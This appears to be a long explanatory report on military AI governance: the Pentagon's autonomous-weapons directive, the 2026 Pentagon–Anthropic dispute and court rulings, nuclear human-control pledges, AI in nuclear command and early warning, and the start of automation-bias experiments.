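Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets out a special review for weapons that choose their own targets. The review did not apply to the strike on the school in Minab, because officers had approved the target and software such as Maven is not a weapon. The directive permits autonomous weapons, though many people think it bans them. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic insisted on a stricter limit in its contracts, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a risk to national security.

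### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The Department of Defense's current rules, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classify weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that chooses its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, identify and rank possible targets and time the shot.

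The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group. Suppose an officer fires a missile at six tanks that a drone has just filmed on a road. The missile is semi-autonomous, even if it picks which of the six to hit. If he sends it to search a valley for any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a model of tank is a general class. The second use needs approval from much higher up, even though the hardware could be identical.

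With either kind of weapon, the people in charge must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". The phrase does not require a human in the loop, since a commander could exercise judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon and then let it choose what to hit. The rule is flexible because a ship under missile attack needs a different arrangement from a drone searching for targets over a city, but this flexibility also lets the Pentagon decide for itself whether it has complied. Patriot's rule of "positive human control" was just as vague.

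Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the displays, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions. These requirements address several of the faults that contributed to the errors of 1988 and 2003.

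Most autonomous weapons also need a *senior review*. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different trio must approve it again before the forces receive it. The exemptions are broad:

| Type of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Autonomous weapon, supervised by an operator, that defends a base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle by hitting equipment during a sudden or massed attack | No |
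| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends drones or crewless vessels by hitting equipment | No |
| Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that selects people as targets | Yes, twice |

Patriot's automatic mode against missiles seems to fit the second row. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Officials are most likely to want a new weapon quickly during a war, so the waiver is available when mistakes would do the most harm.

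None of these rules prohibits a particular type of weapon, as Lawfare points out. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups imagined killer robots stockpiled in the Pentagon's basement, while many people who worked there thought such weapons were forbidden. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made a vague process clear enough for officials to follow, without adding major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers, and noted that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Either the Pentagon had built very few weapons that needed the review, or the exemptions covered most of what it wanted.

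On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could bring a major change in policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress feared the update would weaken safety rules and human involvement. By July, a Senate panel had approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

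CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should extend the directive to the whole software chain leading to a strike, treating it as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current definitions, a program can propose a thousand targets in a day without requiring senior review, as long as a person selects each one.

### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company's terms for military users always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. For more than a year, the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger. It cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputed these facts, which come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District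 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In the autumn of 2025, the two sides began negotiating over a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. His memo included a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

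Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

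Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial dealings with the company, even those unrelated to defence. The war with Iran began the following day, while Claude was still in use within Maven.

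Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo that described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memo. On 4 March, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. He was hardly neutral, since OpenAI had just taken his company's place. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting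 Anthropic in the dispute, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president and Congress can pass a law, but neither can remove a software company's board. If each supplier could set its own conditions, the rules of war would depend on which product an officer was using. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

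Michael gave the example of a December 2025 meeting in which, he said, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide could not wait for a supplier to answer the phone. The government's lawyers also argued that guardrails Anthropic had not disclosed could endanger troops and civilians (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*).

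Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that military decisions belonged to the government. It objected to selling a product for a job the product could not do. Language models can make mistaken judgements or act in ways their makers did not intend, and the risk grows when they have little supervision. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits were based on the company's knowledge of how its own models behave and fail. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

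Part of Anthropic's argument on surveillance was that AI makes possible a kind of monitoring that existing statutes "were not written to address." If so, a promise to stay within the law would give Americans little protection. The same weakness affects autonomous weapons, because the main American rule is a directive that the Pentagon wrote, can waive and is now rewriting. "Any lawful use" therefore allows whatever the Pentagon later decides to permit, within the laws of war and any statute Congress passes.

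The Pentagon and Anthropic are mostly arguing about different questions. The Pentagon has the better argument about who should have the final say. A company's promise is a poor substitute for law, because its owners can change their minds or sell to someone who will. But that authority does not make a model reliable, and the government's own case supports Anthropic on reliability. Its lawyers told the court in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If its testers cannot tell whether a supplier has tampered with a model, they will also struggle to show that the model can safely choose whom to kill.

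Anthropic's reliability argument is limited too, because Amodei was speaking of what "today's technology" could do. The argument could eventually stop applying if someone tests better models for this use and finds them good enough. His argument about surveillance would still apply, since a more capable model makes mass monitoring easier.

The company also could not have enforced its terms. Once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see what users asked it, change it or shut it down. It had a contractual right to object but would have had no direct way of knowing when to use it. This made the "veto" that Hegseth feared much weaker than he suggested, and it also weakened the protection that Anthropic offered the public.

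### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked both the designation and Trump's ban. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she wrote that the case touched on "an important public debate" about military AI, but her rulings did not settle that debate. She accepted throughout that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier.

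On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Michael's memo had warned of backdoors, but the evidence showed that the company had no access to Claude once the military installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, and for this it relied heavily on the company's statements to the press.

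Lin also pointed out that the government was still discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work, which made little sense if officials really feared sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case and was more deferential to the government. In April, it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes two judges at the May hearing. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".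 Anthropic had given roughly the same problem as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Its reasoning depended on the wording of the second law, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as simply to operate or control skilfully, which doesn't require bad intentions. The majority concluded that restrictions on Claude and an unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in an operation.

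Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to stop deceptive sabotage, and that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority's approach could discourage suppliers from disclosing weaknesses in their models. A company that tells the Pentagon about a weakness and refuses to sell its model for the affected use may lose all its military business, while one that keeps quiet and signs the standard clause takes no such risk. If suppliers disclosed less, officials who depend on them to explain how a model fails would have less effective control over what they bought.

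The two rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from the purchases covered by the second law. ABC News reported in late September that Lin's ruling against the wider measures was still in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the court had not decided by mid-November.

### The push for speed

Trump's order of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), made much of the Pentagon's position policy for every national security agency. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Small Wars Journal's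 *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift from prioritizing caution to prioritizing speed.

The order does include safeguards. Commanders remain accountable for how their forces use AI, staff must receive training, and officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It also requires AI systems to be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition describes a human on the loop, but it sets no minimum time for a person to notice an error. Correcting the system after a strike would satisfy the wording, even though it would be too late to help the people hit.

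The Pentagon has reorganised to get more machines into service. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a single manager for crewless systems over the summer. On 30 September, he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up.

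A memo of 30 November set the timetable, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Send Trump a nominee for commander |
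| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The memo describes the mission in terms of scale, cost and rapid adaptation.

Much of what the command buys may not be autonomous in the directive's sense, despite the command's name. A drone can have an operator on the ground who selects every target. But one operator can closely control only a limited number of drones, and a force that buys very large numbers will be under pressure to have each operator supervise more. If an operator watches 20 drones that each need one decision a minute, she has three seconds for each decision. The directive would still require "appropriate" judgement, and officials would have to decide whether three seconds was enough.

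### Must a state automate because its rivals will?

Trump's order justifies the hurry partly by competition, asserting that America's competitors are deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", though it gives no examples. The argument is that an armed force whose machines act at once will beat one that waits for people, so a state that holds back for ethical reasons may lose to one that doesn't.

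The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence for this. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. When a remotely piloted drone loses its link, the pilot can no longer control it, and it may be useless. The former official writing in War on the Rocks says the war showed that AI-enabled weapons were necessary for this reason.

Jamming requires full autonomy only when a drone must find a target that nobody had seen before the link failed. If a pilot selects a tank while the link still works, the drone can steer itself for the last stretch, which the directive treats as semi-autonomous. Finding unseen targets is a real military need, but a narrower one, and the existing rules allow a weapon to do it after a senior review.

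Automation may also fail to give the expected advantage. A state that rushes an unreliable weapon into service may be unable to use it when needed, as happened to the US Army with Patriot in 2003, while a rival that spent another year on testing can still use its own.

Whether a state should match its rival depends on how these costs compare. Suppose that automating alone gains a state 4 points, being the only one not to automate costs it 6, and if both automate, neither gains an advantage. A state that automates also pays for its own accidents. The numbers are invented, but they show when the argument works:

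| Cost of the state's own accidents | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Automate (gain 2 instead of 0) | Automate (lose 2 instead of 6) |
| 5 | Hold back (automating would lose 1) | Automate (lose 5 instead of 6) |
| 8 | Hold back (automating would lose 4) | Hold back (lose 6 instead of 8) |

When accidents do little damage, each state automates regardless of what the other does, and both end up 2 points worse off than if neither had. Only a binding agreement would help, and each side would be tempted to cheat. When accidents do great damage, a state should not automate even if its rival does, so the claim that a state must automate because its rivals will is wrong in that case.

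In the middle case, which may be the most common for grave decisions, each state would rather hold back, but only if it believes the other will too. An exaggerated report about a rival's weapons could start a race that neither side wanted, which is a reason to demand evidence for claims like the one in Trump's order. Believable assurances would help both sides but are hard to give, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly remove the approval step.

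The table also leaves out harm to other countries. A government deciding how fast to automate feels its own losses most, but a faulty weapon may kill civilians in another country, and an accidental clash could draw in states that had no part in the decision. Governments that ignore these harms will automate more than they should, even if they calculate their own interests correctly.

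## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the area where rival governments have come closest to a shared assurance about automation. Since 2022, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of these weapons. Israel and North Korea have made no clear statement. The United States sets a stricter standard for nuclear weapons than for others. Its nuclear policy requires a human in the loop, while the Pentagon's directive for other weapons calls only for "appropriate" human judgement. But the states' promises differ in wording, and some would let machines do almost everything before the launch order.

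### What each state has promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the main statements on human control of nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the earliest joint statement, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Only *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the United States Congress's annual defence act, has the force of law.

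| Statement | What must stay in human hands | Stage it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Information and execution |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| US Congress, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
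| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems", with people taking "the ultimate responsibility" | Not specified |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| Russia, report to the NPT conference, 2026 | human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified |
| United States, report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | Information and execution |
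| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decision |

Pakistan's sentence is weaker than it looks because Pakistan supports the principle and urges others to adopt it but promises nothing about its own weapons. However, Pakistan has also endorsed a 2024 summit document on military AI that repeats the broader wording of the 2022 paper.

Whether a pledge covers only the decision or also the information behind it affects which systems it allows. The Soviet Perimeter system, as its builder described it, would have met the Biden-Xi standard because an officer in a bunker made the final choice, but it would have failed the 2022 standard because sensors alone established that an attack had happened. Lowther and McGiffin, who proposed an American dead hand, would argue that the president had already made the decision in peacetime, so even the system's automatic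 mode might satisfy the Biden-Xi standard. That mode would conflict with section 1638, because nobody would have to act for the response to go ahead. However, Congress wrote only that AI "should not" compromise the principle of requiring human action, and it set no penalty.

American wording has also changed. In 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report left out those four words. The change may mean nothing, but the older version seems to require a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the process could satisfy the newer one.

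In the 2022 paper, the three governments also promised to keep procedures "allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". This promise comes closer to effective control. None of the other sentences in the table mentions time.

### Disputes over the words

In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI and said the human decision-maker is responsible for any use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

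Russia has a point, since Patriot's requirement for "positive human control" achieved little for the same reason. But Russia has also argued that it is too early to discuss rules for AI because states lack a common understanding, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 study by Su, Wan and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Discussion is the obvious way to reach such an understanding, so the two objections together could delay a definition indefinitely.

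Russia did not make its nuclear pledge until 2026. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), an analysis of the Russian report, describes the pledge as encouraging and the first of its kind. In the English version it quotes, Russian leaders exercise "strict control" over nuclear weapons, but a machine translation used by the Arms Control Association has "strict oversight". The wording matters because a general can oversee a system that acts by itself. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His reason was that his forces had not fully studied AI even for routine tasks, an objection that better technology could remove.

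In December 2025, the UN General Assembly asked for more than any of these pledges offers. Its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that no nuclear weapons state supported the resolution.

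Britain, France and the United States voted against a demand that resembles their own 2022 promise, possibly because they prefer to decide for themselves what that promise means. But the resolution opens by calling for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which nuclear-armed states may have disliked more than the part about AI. The votes therefore don't prove that anyone plans to automate a launch.

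Some countries without nuclear weapons dislike the pledges for the opposite reason. Su and colleagues report that the United States had wanted a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in its 2023 declaration on the military use of AI, but dropped it when officials from non-nuclear states objected. These officials feared that endorsing human control over a nuclear launch would suggest that a launch was acceptable as long as a human ordered it.

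### Shenzhen and Manchester

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed on a human role in all military decisions that use AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

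This would go beyond the agreement with Biden, because it includes conventional war. But "major" could exclude a single drone strike or an air-defence launch, and such an incident can start a larger war. The evidence for the new agreement is also weaker. Both governments published the 2024 sentence in their own accounts of the meeting, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the new agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

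Britain wants a more formal agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal concerns AI in general, but it includes disclosure and independent checks, which the nuclear pledges lack. All nine nuclear-armed states except Pakistan, Israel and North Korea belong to the G20.

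### What AI could do before a human decides

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to reject letting an algorithm launch missiles by itself. AI is more likely to enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) at stages before a launch, where Shanahan fears it will shape what leaders believe. No state has said publicly how it uses AI in NC3, so much of what follows concerns possible uses.

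Software already helps decide which sensor signals might be a missile. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a machine-learning program that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is probably a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. But if operators can't see what the program removed, they can't notice when it discards a real missile.

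Someone must then judge whether the remaining signals amount to an attack. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts miss. Agahi warns that the meaning of a launch depends on its political and military setting, which an AI system may not understand. Combining the data can also hide how many independent sources there are. If an adviser tells a president that an attack is 95% likely, the president cannot tell whether a satellite and a radar agreed or whether one faulty computer supplied both readings.

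Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, because a realistic simulation includes everything the sensors would report. But an AI with its own connection to the satellites and radars could have noticed that they had detected no attack, while one that received only NORAD's processed data could not.

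Using AI to draft the options for a response may influence the decision even more, because leaders under pressure tend to choose from the list in front of them. Suppose a program ranks possible strikes by how many enemy missiles each would destroy. Waiting ten minutes for another radar reading would destroy none, so it would come last or not appear. The president would still decide, but from a list that favours attack. Lin sees less danger in using AI in peacetime to plan, say, a cruise missile's flight path, because planners have a clear measure of success and time to check the result. When AI recommends a course of action during a crisis, leaders have no clear measure of success and no time to check the recommendation.

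AI could also handle communications, for instance by routing messages around damaged links or detecting intruders. A mistake there might delay an order to stop or a report that an alarm was false. Section 1638 addresses part of this problem by stating that AI should not compromise the checks that confirm an order is genuine. Leaders may also receive false information from outside the nuclear system. Su and colleagues note that AI-generated fakes spread widely during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

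That conflict also showed how little time people may have to decide. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of which struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. A person who decided in that time would satisfy the principle that Pakistan supports, but would have less time than the Patriot crew had before it shot down the British Tornado. Su and colleagues think this time pressure gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to speed up its assessments.

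AI can raise the nuclear danger without being part of NC3. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites during a conventional war. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might take their loss as the start of a disarming strike. Of the pledges in the table, perhaps only China's reference to "all relevant weapons systems" would cover such an AI. In a similar case on the ground, AI-guided Ukrainian drones have already damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers.

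### Why nobody can check

During the Cold War, governments could use satellites to count missile silos and watch submarines under construction. Software is harder to monitor because it runs indoors and much of it has civilian uses. Lin writes that an inspector would have to read the code actually running on a computer, and that a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

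Governments would also have a strong reason to refuse such an inspection, because it could show an enemy how to deceive or disable their command system. Even a complete reading of the code might confirm only that an officer has formal control of a launch, not that she has effective control. Inspectors could learn something about her effective control by watching exercises, but a government could stage those.

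Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements in general. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement would not become obsolete as fast as people fear, even though AI changes quickly. Much of the technology is also commercial, so its testing standards are partly public and easier to cite in an agreement. These points make an agreement easier to write, but they don't make violations easier to detect. Diplomacy is also going badly. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and the NPT conference ended in May without an agreed document.

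An unverified pledge can still be useful at home, because officers or legislators who object to a new system can cite it. Singer expects most leaders to want to keep the launch decision themselves, and such leaders would keep the pledge without inspections. Pledges are weakest when made by a government that fears losing its forces in a surprise attack, since it has the most to gain from secretly breaking them.

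### Could AI strengthen human control?

In section 1638, Congress also said it hoped AI would make early-warning networks and strategic communications more secure. According to Agahi, software could, for example, compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect when a sensor's readings look like those of a broken instrument. This would give officers a better reason to dismiss a false alarm, and perhaps more time to do so.

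Some of these gains don't require AI, as NORAD's simple fixes after the chip failure of 1980 showed.

AI might do more to prevent unauthorised use. The Pentagon continuously evaluates everyone who works with nuclear weapons for signs of trouble such as debt, drug misuse or security violations. Lin suggests that AI could search the large volume of information involved and refer worrying cases to a person. It could also help confirm a worker's identity at a door by recognising how they walk.

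As an invented example, suppose that 10 out of 10,000 workers are dangerous, and that a program flags 90% of them along with 2% of everyone else. It would flag 9 dangerous people and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right. The program could still be useful, because investigators would have weeks to look into 209 people instead of 10,000. A missile warning system whose warnings were right 4% of the time would be much more dangerous, because leaders would have only minutes to check each one. The program would also need careful reviewers, or harmless people could be treated much as the Dutch tax office treated families with high risk scores.

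Critics of AI in early warning point to the lack of training data and the risk of enemy deception, and they also fear that better software could make the overall system less safe. Agahi sees benefits in AI but also cites the strike on the school in Minab as a warning about relying on assessments that nobody has properly checked. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI may speed up a crisis so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

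Another objection is that better warning could encourage leaders to depend on it more. Su and colleagues note that a state can only plan to launch on warning if it trusts its sensors. If AI halved the number of false alarms but led a government to switch from waiting for the first explosion to launching on warning, the risk of an accidental war would probably rise. China is building a more capable network of warning sensors, and American officials think it may be moving towards launch on warning, though there is no direct evidence that AI is involved.

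### Turning the pledges into rules

A *fail-safe review* is a comprehensive, independent examination of whether a state's nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in 2022, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold them regularly and to include AI. Williams points out that earlier reviews could assume a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. Both assumptions may be wrong for AI. She adds that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand the models.

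A government can do this without trusting or inspecting anyone else, which makes it the most practical proposal. But the findings would probably stay secret, so outsiders would have to take the government's word that the reviewers were independent and that officials had acted on their advice. Odom had a similar worry when he asked for an outside commission in 1980.

Reviewers would also need a way to tell acceptable uses from dangerous ones. Lin offers six conditions that make a use less risky:

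- a mistake would do little harm
- companies already use AI for something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can compare it with a known right answer
- the rest of the system still works if the AI fails
- something else can prevent the worst consequences of a failure

Predicting which missile parts will soon wear out meets most of these conditions, but judging during a crisis whether an enemy intends to attack meets very few.

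Other proposals would prohibit particular functions. In 2023, members of Congress introduced a bill to deny federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Section 1638, which did become law, does not ban such funding. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as a drone that carries a nuclear warhead and chooses its own target. They think no such system is in operation yet, which should make these systems easier to give up, though Russia is reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle capable of carrying a nuclear weapon, because otherwise a state could call its drones conventional and fit them with nuclear warheads later.

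In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose setting a limit on risk instead of prescribing who or what does each job. They take the idea from American regulators of nuclear power, who decided in 1986 that a reactor's chance of a large radioactive release should be below one in a million per year. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million per year. Analysts would list the ways an accident could begin, then estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail.

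Suppose an AI system falsely reports a missile attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss the error 1 time in 100, operators who check the data miss it 1 time in 100, and leaders who receive the false warning order a launch 1 time in 100. Multiplying these hypothetical figures gives a one in ten million risk of a mistaken launch per year. But suppose the operators rely on the same faulty data as the backup systems, and so miss half of the errors that the backups miss. The risk rises 50-fold, to one in 200,000 per year, even though a human is still in the loop. This supports Saltini and Pan's claim that a promise of human control, with no limit on risk, offers "little more than an illusion of safety".

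The proposal's weakness is that nobody can measure such small risks well. Even if the yearly chance of an accidental launch had been as high as 1 in 100, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would have been about 45%. Nobody can therefore tell from the record whether a system meets a limit of one in ten million. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that human and organisational failures are especially hard to estimate, and that the calculation may prove impossible. Attempting it could still help by revealing where two safeguards depend on the same data, even if the final number is unreliable.

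States could also agree on what to do when something goes wrong. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Su and colleagues propose dedicated hotlines for incidents involving AI, and think one could be particularly useful between India and Pakistan. A state could use a hotline to explain an accidental launch or a stray drone, and its explanation would not depend on the warning system that raised the alarm. However, a call cannot prove that no attack is coming, because an attacker could lie.

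## Experiments on people who take AI advice and on AI models in simulated crises

A pledge to keep humans in charge of a decision does little if they accept whatever a machine recommends, and may do harm if they ignore the machine when it is right. Accidents can't show how common either mistake is, because investigators mostly study cases that went wrong. Researchers have therefore given many people a simplified version of such a decision and counted their errors. Others have had language models play or advise national leaders in simulated nuclear crises, to see what advice officials might get from them.

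### Friend or enemy?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and only part of the aircraft visible. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. Some read that this adviser was an AI algorithm, others that it was a human analyst. The survey described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing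 and training" or as still in training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

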